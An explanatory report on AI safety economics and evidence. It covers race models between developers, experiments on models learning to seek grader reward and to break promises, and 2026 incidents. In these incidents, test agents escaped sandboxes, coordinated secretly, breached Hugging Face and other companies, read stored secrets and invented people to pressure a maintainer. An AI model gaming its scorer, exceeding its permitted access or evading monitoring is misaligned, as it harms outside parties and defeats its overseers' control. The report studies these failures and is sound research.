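Suppose a company's payoff is 10 if both it and its rival are careful (a), 0 if only it is careful (b), 8 if only its rival is careful (c) and 4 if both are careless (d). The company should then be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above two thirds. If companies come to see a race between careless developers as more dangerous, so that d falls to 1, a chance above one third is enough. But if c rises to 12, the company should be careless however likely its rival is to be careful. In that case, trust between companies helps only after something else, such as a regulator or an insurer, has reduced the reward for being careless alone.

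Companies that deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to cooperate, since each can punish the other later. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid AI progress could remove this incentive by making the race more like a single encounter.

### Safer technology, riskier choices

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft about rival states, that safety research can backfire even though it makes precautions easier to take. Each state in their model can deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A disaster harms both states.

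In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, the weaker version of the technology carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. When the risk from the most powerful version is above about 20%, neither state deploys that version until it has fully mastered the technology. When the risk is below about 17%, both states deploy it at every stage. If the technology becomes safer and this risk falls to 16%, a state that switches from the weaker version to the most powerful one more than triples the risk of that deployment, an effect economists call risk compensation.

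A large enough improvement in safety outweighs this effect. Bitter rivals may also be deploying their most powerful technology already, in which case making it safer reduces the total risk. A similar effect could occur at an AI company that releases a model because it has new safeguards. Whether such a release adds to the total risk depends on how well the safeguards work and what the company would have done otherwise.

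Stafford and colleagues also disagree with the older model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the race is dangerous when the lead is small. In the race between states that Stafford and colleagues model, a capable competitor that has fallen behind may be more dangerous than one that has caught up, because it can win only by cutting corners.

### The models of 2026

The newest models give companies a wider range of choices about speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. With more companies, speed increases and safety falls. Above a critical number, companies keep racing even though each expects to lose more than it gains from building AGI. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit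 a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, study how competing companies might stop developing a dangerous technology. They quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic saying in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. In the model, two firms push a technology forward until each stops for good. Both may go on until disaster is certain if news of a rival's stop travels slowly enough, or if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. Faster news usually helps, but at middling levels of trust it can lead each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

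Their next model drops the irreversible stop and lets firms slow down, pause and resume. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that safety knowledge grows at a fixed speed g, as a fraction of the fastest possible AI development. Disaster becomes possible only when AI gets ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Let λ be the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as costly as the actual, possibly rising, risk does. Then:

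- If λ < (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, and lasting restraint is not.
- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, firms may settle into either racing or restraint.
- If λ > (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Firms are therefore most likely to race when they think the danger is small, which is a problem if they are wrong. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress for six months before deployment can build a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. This gives outsiders a reason to monitor internal deployment as well as public releases.

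*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, companies that race get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much computing power each may spend on capability research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If they keep racing but each must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, the chance falls only to about 54%.

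These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed diminishing returns to safety spending. He also assumed the size of the prize and that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research. He then calculated how much arriving earlier must improve a company's odds of winning for that allocation to make sense. Because the model assumes the allocation, it cannot be evidence that competition drives real companies to that speed.

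The models differ on how much one careful company can slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to safety leads competitors to slow down as well. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it gave the reason that its rivals would press ahead, which is closer to Gan's result.

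### How far the assumptions hold

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the race has a single winner, but Askell and colleagues note that companies entering a market later often do better, because they can learn from the first company's research and mistakes. AI development may also have no point at which one developer has won. A smaller reward for being first would reduce the pressure to race, but developers may race even without a single winner. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, both firms earn profits throughout and still race when the risk is low.

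The assumption that safety always slows development is too strong. Training on human feedback makes a model better behaved and easier to sell. Safety and speed conflict over measures that bring in no revenue, such as delaying a release to test for rare disasters, and many dedicated safety measures are of this kind. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes to the other extreme by assuming that safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate whatever the competitors do, which its author lists as a limitation.

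The original race also has no customers or regulators who punish accidents. Adding a penalty f, which only the company that causes a disaster pays, changes the most safety the leader can afford to

s = (Δ(1 + f) + f) / (e + f), up to a maximum of 1.

A penalty worth half the prize raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8 when the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. Askell and colleagues think such penalties are the most likely reason why drug companies, which also gain by being early, don't race to the bottom on safety. The penalty for a catastrophe may be much weaker than it looks, because no company can pay for more damage than it is worth, customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, and nobody may be left to bring a lawsuit.

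Real people may not calculate the way these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a repeated race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps but added to that player's own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option, and their general attitude to risk made no significant difference either. Both results went against the preregistered hypotheses. In a later exploratory analysis, players were more likely to make unsafe choices after a rival did so, and falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices. This fits the idea that developers who fall behind are more dangerous, but the players risked only their own winnings,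 and a new experiment is needed to confirm the pattern.

Nobody has measured enmity between real AI companies, or how much each values being first. The race model also assumes that every team knows exactly how likely its own AI is to cause a disaster. Real developers don't know this, and AI researchers' estimates of the danger differ enormously. A company that releases a powerful AI system with few precautions may be responding to pressure from a competitor, or it may sincerely believe that the system is safe. The mathematical models cannot distinguish these explanations. Doing so would take evidence from inside the company about what its managers believed and which rivals they were watching when they decided.

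## Experiments on models trained with and without safety measures

Researchers can come close to comparing a single model with and without safety measures, a comparison they cannot make for a whole company. They can test copies saved at different points in training, or build two versions that differ in one respect and compare how they behave. These experiments measure tendencies and abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, such as a habit of cheating or skill at breaking into computers, rather than catastrophe itself.

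### What training for a high score teaches

Reward hacking, such as a model tampering with the tests of its code, arises in ordinary training without anyone planning it. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models that had learned to hack their rewards also misbehaved more on prompts unlike the ones in their training. This broader misbehavior is worse than the cheating itself because developers who can block a known cheat still cannot list everything it might spread to.

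One remedy is inoculation prompting, where the developer tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable. The model is then no longer rewarded for something the developer seems to forbid, and less misbehaviour spreads. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes this remedy as partial because models can still generalise badly after it.

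A study by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI is close to a direct test of Cotra's prediction that models would learn to please their graders. Such a test is hard to design because, when the grader and the developer want the same thing, a model that aims to please the grader behaves just like one that aims to do what the developer wants. Writing the grader's preference into the prompt doesn't help much, because a capable model may recognise the test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a trap and wrote its code to suit the user.

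Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs before testing it, using two invented worlds. In one, the automatic grader that scores code during training prefers double quotation marks, while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. In the other, the preferences are swapped. A language model expanded each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each world's documents and gave both copies the same programming tasks. The documents described the authorities' preferences but never an AI's behavior, so neither copy could simply imitate behavior it had read about.

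Let R₁ be the share of programs with double quotation marks when the grader prefers them, and R₂ the share when the leadership does. The measure of reward-seeking is

ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂)).

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithms adjust for the little room that a rate already near 0% or 100% has to move. The experiment includes an opposing authority because, in early trials, a model that learned only what the grader liked would often infer that users liked it too. The model could then have been serving the users rather than the grader.

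To check the method, the researchers built three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and trained each to please a different authority. On short programming problems, the measure identified the right authority every time. On the other three sets of tasks, it was less reliable for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attributed this partly to the original model, which already favoured the grader.

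### Results from OpenAI's o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capability and included no safety training, so it is unusually good evidence about what happens by default. At each checkpoint the researchers trained 36 versions, covering three points of coding style and every pairing, in both directions, of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law.

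Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model became more responsive to the grader relative to every other authority during training. Differences in its responsiveness to the other authorities changed comparatively little, so it was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general. The size of the effect varied between sets. Of the four that the researchers also used to check their method, two showed a clear rise and two gave mixed results.

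Because a preference about quotation marks is harmless, Højmark and colleagues repeated the procedure using honesty instead. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
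|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were higher when the grader rewarded finishing, by a factor of about 2 for the early checkpoint and almost 70 for the late one. The late checkpoint's written reasoning often made the choice explicit. In one run, it cited the leadership's view that any broken commitment is a failure, concluded that the grader would fail an honest answer, and used the tool anyway. The pattern was the same in a second test, in which the model could complete its task only by falsifying regulatory reports.

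The 87% rate is close to the late checkpoint's rate before any training on the documents, so the documents did not teach the model to break promises. The model already broke them in most runs, and it almost stopped once it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Changing what the grader seemed to reward was enough to change the behaviour, which a developer could find encouraging. But honesty that depends on a grader may disappear where the model expects no grader, or a careless one.

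Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to cheat on coding tests, as in Anthropic's study.

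The o3 result comes from one training run of one family of models, and mostly from short tasks. The experiment had no matching run with safety training, so it cannot show how much of the tendency such training would have removed. Other evidence collected by Højmark and colleagues suggests that safety training does not remove all of it. Anthropic has a large safety programme, yet a monitor reading the internal activity of its Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. A model must be aware of a grader to obey it, but awareness alone does not show that it does.

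In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, which would mean that reinforcement learning does not always produce it. The method may also have missed it. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor setup. So far, there is good evidence that ordinary training can produce reward-seeking, but not that it usually does.

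### Why some training might encourage it more

A theory of when reward-seeking spreads would help explain why o3 and Olmo differ. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that quantifies the pressures making a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers verified the framework on several training setups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

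Suppose, for illustration, that a developer rewards a model 1,000 times, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind of task can earn at most 10 of those rewards, while a habit of working out what the grader will reward can earn all 1,000. With only two kinds of task, each trick could earn up to 500, so the general habit would have much less of an advantage.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis. It asked how diverse training must be for reward-seeking to win when the habit starts out rare. The boundary was roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, which corresponds to

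D = A × p^(−b),

where D is the diversity of the training, p is the initial probability of reward-seeking reasoning, and A and b are constants. If b were 1, a habit that started out a hundred times rarer would need training a hundred times more diverse.

This matters for AI development without dedicated safety measures because developers have commercial reasons to diversify training, which makes models useful for more things. If the prediction is right, a company could make its models more reward-seeking just by improving its product in this way. However, the theory explains how common a trait becomes, not how much damage it does, and it applies only to traits that someone has thought to measure.

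### Whether specific safeguards help

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge, whereas filtering the pretraining data aims to prevent the model from learning it. This difference matters most after a developer releases a model's weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering pretraining data builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has since tried something similar on a very large scale. It removed cyber-related data from both the training text and the reinforcement learning environments before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, while keeping general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company also had a similar version with that data left in, which allows a direct comparison that is rarely available.

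*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The version without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the gain over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). They probably didn't remove more because finding software flaws depends heavily on understanding software, an ability Moonshot wanted to keep.

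The value of a reduction that size depends on what other people can already download. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The cuts moved Kimi K3.1 Pro from almost five points ahead of that rival to almost five points behind it. They may therefore have considerably reduced the marginal risk of the release, even though the model is far better at hacking than its predecessor. This argument is weaker if every developer compares its model with the most capable one already available, because the common level of capability can still rise with each release that comes close to it.

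Developers can also train for good conduct directly. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), and found broad improvements on alignment tests. It did not publish the details of its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, built their own dataset. They reproduced the result with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, which improved even in subjects outside its training. The benefit was much weaker in other models. They suspect that their data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

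Targeted training also works on faults that researchers know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods significantly reduced each failure while largely preserving the model's general ability. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not worked on, to longer conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours, were less effective.

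These results are evidence that safety training achieves something. They are harder to interpret if the model is a reward-seeker, meaning that it aims at its grader's approval, because such a model should also do well on an honesty benchmark. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence of this problem from earlier work, in which alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. A developer would learn more by measuring reward-seeking before and after the safety training than from the benchmark score alone.

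### Comparing one developer's models with another's

A cruder way to study safety work is to compare released models from companies that seem to do different amounts of it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published comparisons that people could use for this. In 2025 CAISI tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the DeepSeek models lagged behind the others in performance, cost, security and adoption.

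BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests in jailbreaking tests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as agents running on the US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In these simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing messages and ran malware. The 12-fold difference is hard to judge without the underlying rates, since 12% against 1% is much less alarming than 96% against 8%.

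It is tempting to read the difference between 94% and 8% as the effect of safety work. But the observed gap has two parts:

observed gap = effect of safety work + gap that would remain if both companies did the same safety work.

The observed gap in compliance is 86 percentage points. If a DeepSeek model with American-style safety training complied with 30% of the requests instead of 94%, safety training would account for 64 of those points. The true figure is unknown because nobody has trained such a model.

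The companies differ in many other ways that could affect the second part. They used different training data, and the US models were more capable. GovConExec reports that the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. A more capable model might be better at spotting a malicious instruction, regardless of how much safety work its developer did. CAISI also measured how the models behaved, not how much safety work went into them, so readers are assuming that some models received more of it than others.

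The evaluator also had an interest in the outcome. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* explains that the study was part of President Trump's AI Action Plan. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". This interest may have influenced what the study measured and which models it compared, though it does not make the measurements wrong. Comparing DeepSeek only with gpt-oss would be fairer in at least one respect, since both have open weights.

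Later evaluations also provide little evidence about precautions against severe harm. CAISI's results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which NIST published, cover hacking, mathematics, science and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. A weak hacking score may even look like caution when the developer has not managed to build a stronger model.

Copying between companies also makes their models harder to compare. After tests found Kimi K3 well behind leading US models in cyberattacks, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connected the result to an accusation by the US science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot had trained K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If that is true, some of K3's behaviour, good or bad, may come from Anthropic's training rather than Moonshot's. Moonshot's two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro are much better evidence about a safeguard,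 since they share a developer and most of their training.

### From a test score to a catastrophe

A dangerous result in a laboratory is several steps away from mass death. For misuse, the chance of catastrophe is roughly

P(model has the ability) × P(someone gets dangerous help from it) × P(the help is enough to cause a catastrophe),

where each probability assumes that the steps before it have happened. Capability tests inform the first term and jailbreaking tests inform the second. If a safeguard halves one term and the others stay the same, it halves the risk. Without estimates of the other terms, however, nobody can tell whether the risk fell from 10% to 5% or from one in a million to half that. The other terms may not stay the same either, for instance if the safeguard persuades a company to release a stronger model.

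The experiments on reward-seeking are even further from the outcome people fear. They can refute the claim that training never produces unwanted aims, and show whether a particular measure weakens those aims. But a model breaking a promise about a file-editing tool does not show that it would try, or be able, to take control of anything. Good behaviour in the same test would not rule that out either, for the reasons Byrnes gave.

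The best direct evidence on whether language models help people cause harm comes from biology, and it is fairly reassuring. Language models beat experts on some benchmarks of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, which has led to fears that they could help a novice make a weapon. But these benchmarks do not test whether a novice can ask the right questions or has the hands-on skill to carry out the answers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a physical laboratory with or without access to language models. Access made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

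The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group, so they could not choose a method to suit the result. The study is strong evidence against a large benefit to beginners from the models of mid-2025, but weaker evidence against a moderate one. With two groups of about 76 people each, if 10% of those without AI and 20% of those with it finished the work, the models would have doubled the success rate, but the difference would not be statistically significant on a standard test.

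The trial also left out people who already have some training, and models have improved a great deal since. Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 crossed its lower weapons threshold is consistent with the trial's result because it concerns a newer model and people with a basic technical background. A new trial of current models, with participants who have basic laboratory training, would give better evidence than either.

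## Accidents during laboratory research in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems while companies and a government institute were testing the models. Nobody had planned these attacks on outsiders' systems, so they are closer than any experiment to the accidents people worry about. The break-in at Hugging Face in July is the best documented.

### How a routine test led to a break-in

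OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a dangerous-capability evaluation with 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. When it first disclosed the attack, OpenAI (2026) said it had turned off the filters that stop its released models from doing high-risk hacking, to measure the most the models could do. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated test environment that gave the agents no direct access to the internet.

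According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble had begun in May, when an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get round the restriction, and within days other agents were using a shared internal service to leave each other notes asking for missing files. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed the notes and the unauthorised access at about that time.

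On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and to the agents' improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents used the shared service so heavily that it stopped working. Staff then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they knew about. The leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board.

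Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and early the next day agents regained internet access through a flaw unknown to OpenAI. They found Hugging Face users' login credentials that were already exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they combined these with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production servers, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI noticed none of this while it was happening. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached its data. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, when agents were attacking its internal systems. Staff began shutting the tests down about five and a half hours later, and in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Staff connected the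 two cases on 20 July, 23 days after the June alert. The attack would probably not have happened if the on-call team had stopped the tests in June and OpenAI had restarted them only once it understood what the agents were doing.

Three researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' conduct. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in, even though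 they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

A research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the damage. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now a public product.

OpenAI at first believed the agents had been looking for the test answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce a correct-looking answer to any task. The agents mistakenly expected an automated scorer to check whether they had obtained their answers legitimately. Most that joined the attack wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. This resembles Cotra's prediction that models would play the training game, and it went much further than the broken promises in the reward-seeking experiments. However, the agents aimed their deception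 almost entirely at the scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

### OpenAI's account of the causes

OpenAI traced the agents' conduct partly to their training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward. OpenAI later found in its training records that agents had probed systems outside their tasks more and more often during one of the runs that produced the internal model. Unauthorised messages between agents did not become much more common overall, but serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents should not have had, rose sharply.

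Unsolvable tasks also played a large part. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, or 22%, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(93 / 22) ÷ (7 / 78) ≈ 47.

An unsolved task may still be solvable, but the ExploitGym paper had suggested that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI also let some agents work on the tasks for far longer than its products allow, and agents that could work longer were more likely to join the message board.

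OpenAI already had automated systems that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had concentrated them on its employees' use of coding agents. It used them much less in training and testing, where it had also removed its filters. When staff saw warning signs, they had no clear procedure for who should decide whether to stop. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

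OpenAI describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, agents that kept working for a long time, and messages that drew other agents in. None of these is rare by itself. Difficult tests often include tasks that nobody has solved, companies are trying to build agents that work for longer, and OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes since May. A company that runs tests on this scale should expect these conditions to coincide eventually.

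This account of the causes also comes largely from OpenAI. Under OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood, their investigation did not cover how well the company's safeguards worked, its internal investigation or its planned repairs, and covered little outside 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators, who took no payment, say this left out nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

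### The 100-fold comparison

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. The test compared the short, general instructions that OpenAI normally gives research models with the instructions and supporting software of a released product. The product's instructions and software could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than 99%.

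OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. It did not publish the rates or the number of runs, and a fall from 50% to 0.5% would have very different consequences from a fall from 1% to 0.01%. It says the rate "can" drop this far but does not say how far it usually drops. The technical report calls the product ChatGPT in one passage and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in another. The instructions and the software changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents, which makes the result harder for others to check.

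The comparison still matters because the measures tested are easy to implement. OpenAI's production instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. The company had good reason to switch off filters that would have blocked the test, but much less reason to leave out an instruction to stay inside the test. If even half of the reported effect is real, a paragraph of such instructions would have been one of the most effective safety measures available.

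The figure does not apply directly to the attack because the agents did not act independently. Most joined after another agent had found a way in and shared it. Dividing 700 agents by 100 gives seven, but seven determined agents might have drawn in hundreds of others or found nothing. The number of agents launched also matters. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents and only one in 10,000 tried to break out, it should still expect about three attempts.

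OpenAI also says that its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before an agent carries them out, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record the company tested. It says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Neither safeguard was in use at the time. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI tested them on an attack it had already studied in detail. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the alert on 27 June did not lead to action.

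### What OpenAI changed

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model and its derivatives. It also delayed its next model, Astra, while it re-examined its safety practices, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported.

The company is rebuilding its research systems so that agents in high-risk tests have no direct or indirect route to the internet, and so that the failure of one barrier does not make the others fail. It is extending automated monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing, and to every setting where a model can use tools. It has also promised to test the alignment of models it uses only internally, and to set thresholds for interrupting a training run when a model starts to misbehave.

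The most important change may be that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In June, the tests continued because the people on duty saw no need to stop them. Severe alerts now call in staff at any hour, and OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

Several of these measures were still in development when OpenAI described them in August, and the company had not yet published evidence of how well they worked. OpenAI also acknowledged in July that its first emergency controls were slowing its research. A developer in a close race has reason to avoid such delays, and OpenAI accepted them only after an attack that the whole industry was watching.

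### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins among 141,006 test runs, and the company found a fourth in August. All four happened in hacking exercises built by Irregular, an outside partner. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

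In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of its exercise, and continued after recognising that the company was real. An internal research model broke into another company's systems but stopped once it concluded that the systems were unrelated to the exercise.

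Anthropic first judged these cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software through which a model acts. On that view, Claude had behaved reasonably given false information. Anthropic changed its mind in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and gave it clearer signs that it was on the real internet. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue.

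Anthropic's audits before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The improvement is large, but 30% is still alarming for models from a company with a big safety programme. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour, partly because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation.

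Anthropic's precautions had a gap much like OpenAI's. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company spent the spring strengthening its internal security and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But it overlooked the tests, especially those run by outside partners, where it relied mainly on the test environment being sealed. Anthropic now asks partners to check that the environment is sealed before each test, confirm that the task is solvable, state what is off limits, and monitor the model while it works.

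### Tests at other institutions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an accident in late July. It had deliberately given models internet access to measure what they could do with the resources of a capable human attacker, and it had turned off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, in 10 of 122 test runs.

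In the worst run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. It has found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

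Some of the tasks had a fault that led the agent to believe no legitimate solution existed. This fault can't fully explain why the agent broke the rules, because the agent also did so in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not say for certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

Less is public about a similar accident at Meta. DHInsights reports that Meta disclosed in early August that one of its models had breached an outside company during a test.

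### How common is this?

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR began the list for a report covering February and March 2026. Most of the cases are much milder than the attacks of that summer. In 25 of the 44, the agent exceeded its task and tried to conceal something, and in five the concealment could have fooled a user who looked closely. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs.

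METR took 18 of the cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting after a quick review of more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. An AI agent found another 24 in public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. A Claude model then graded how severe each case was. METR warns that it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies failed to notice or decided not to report.

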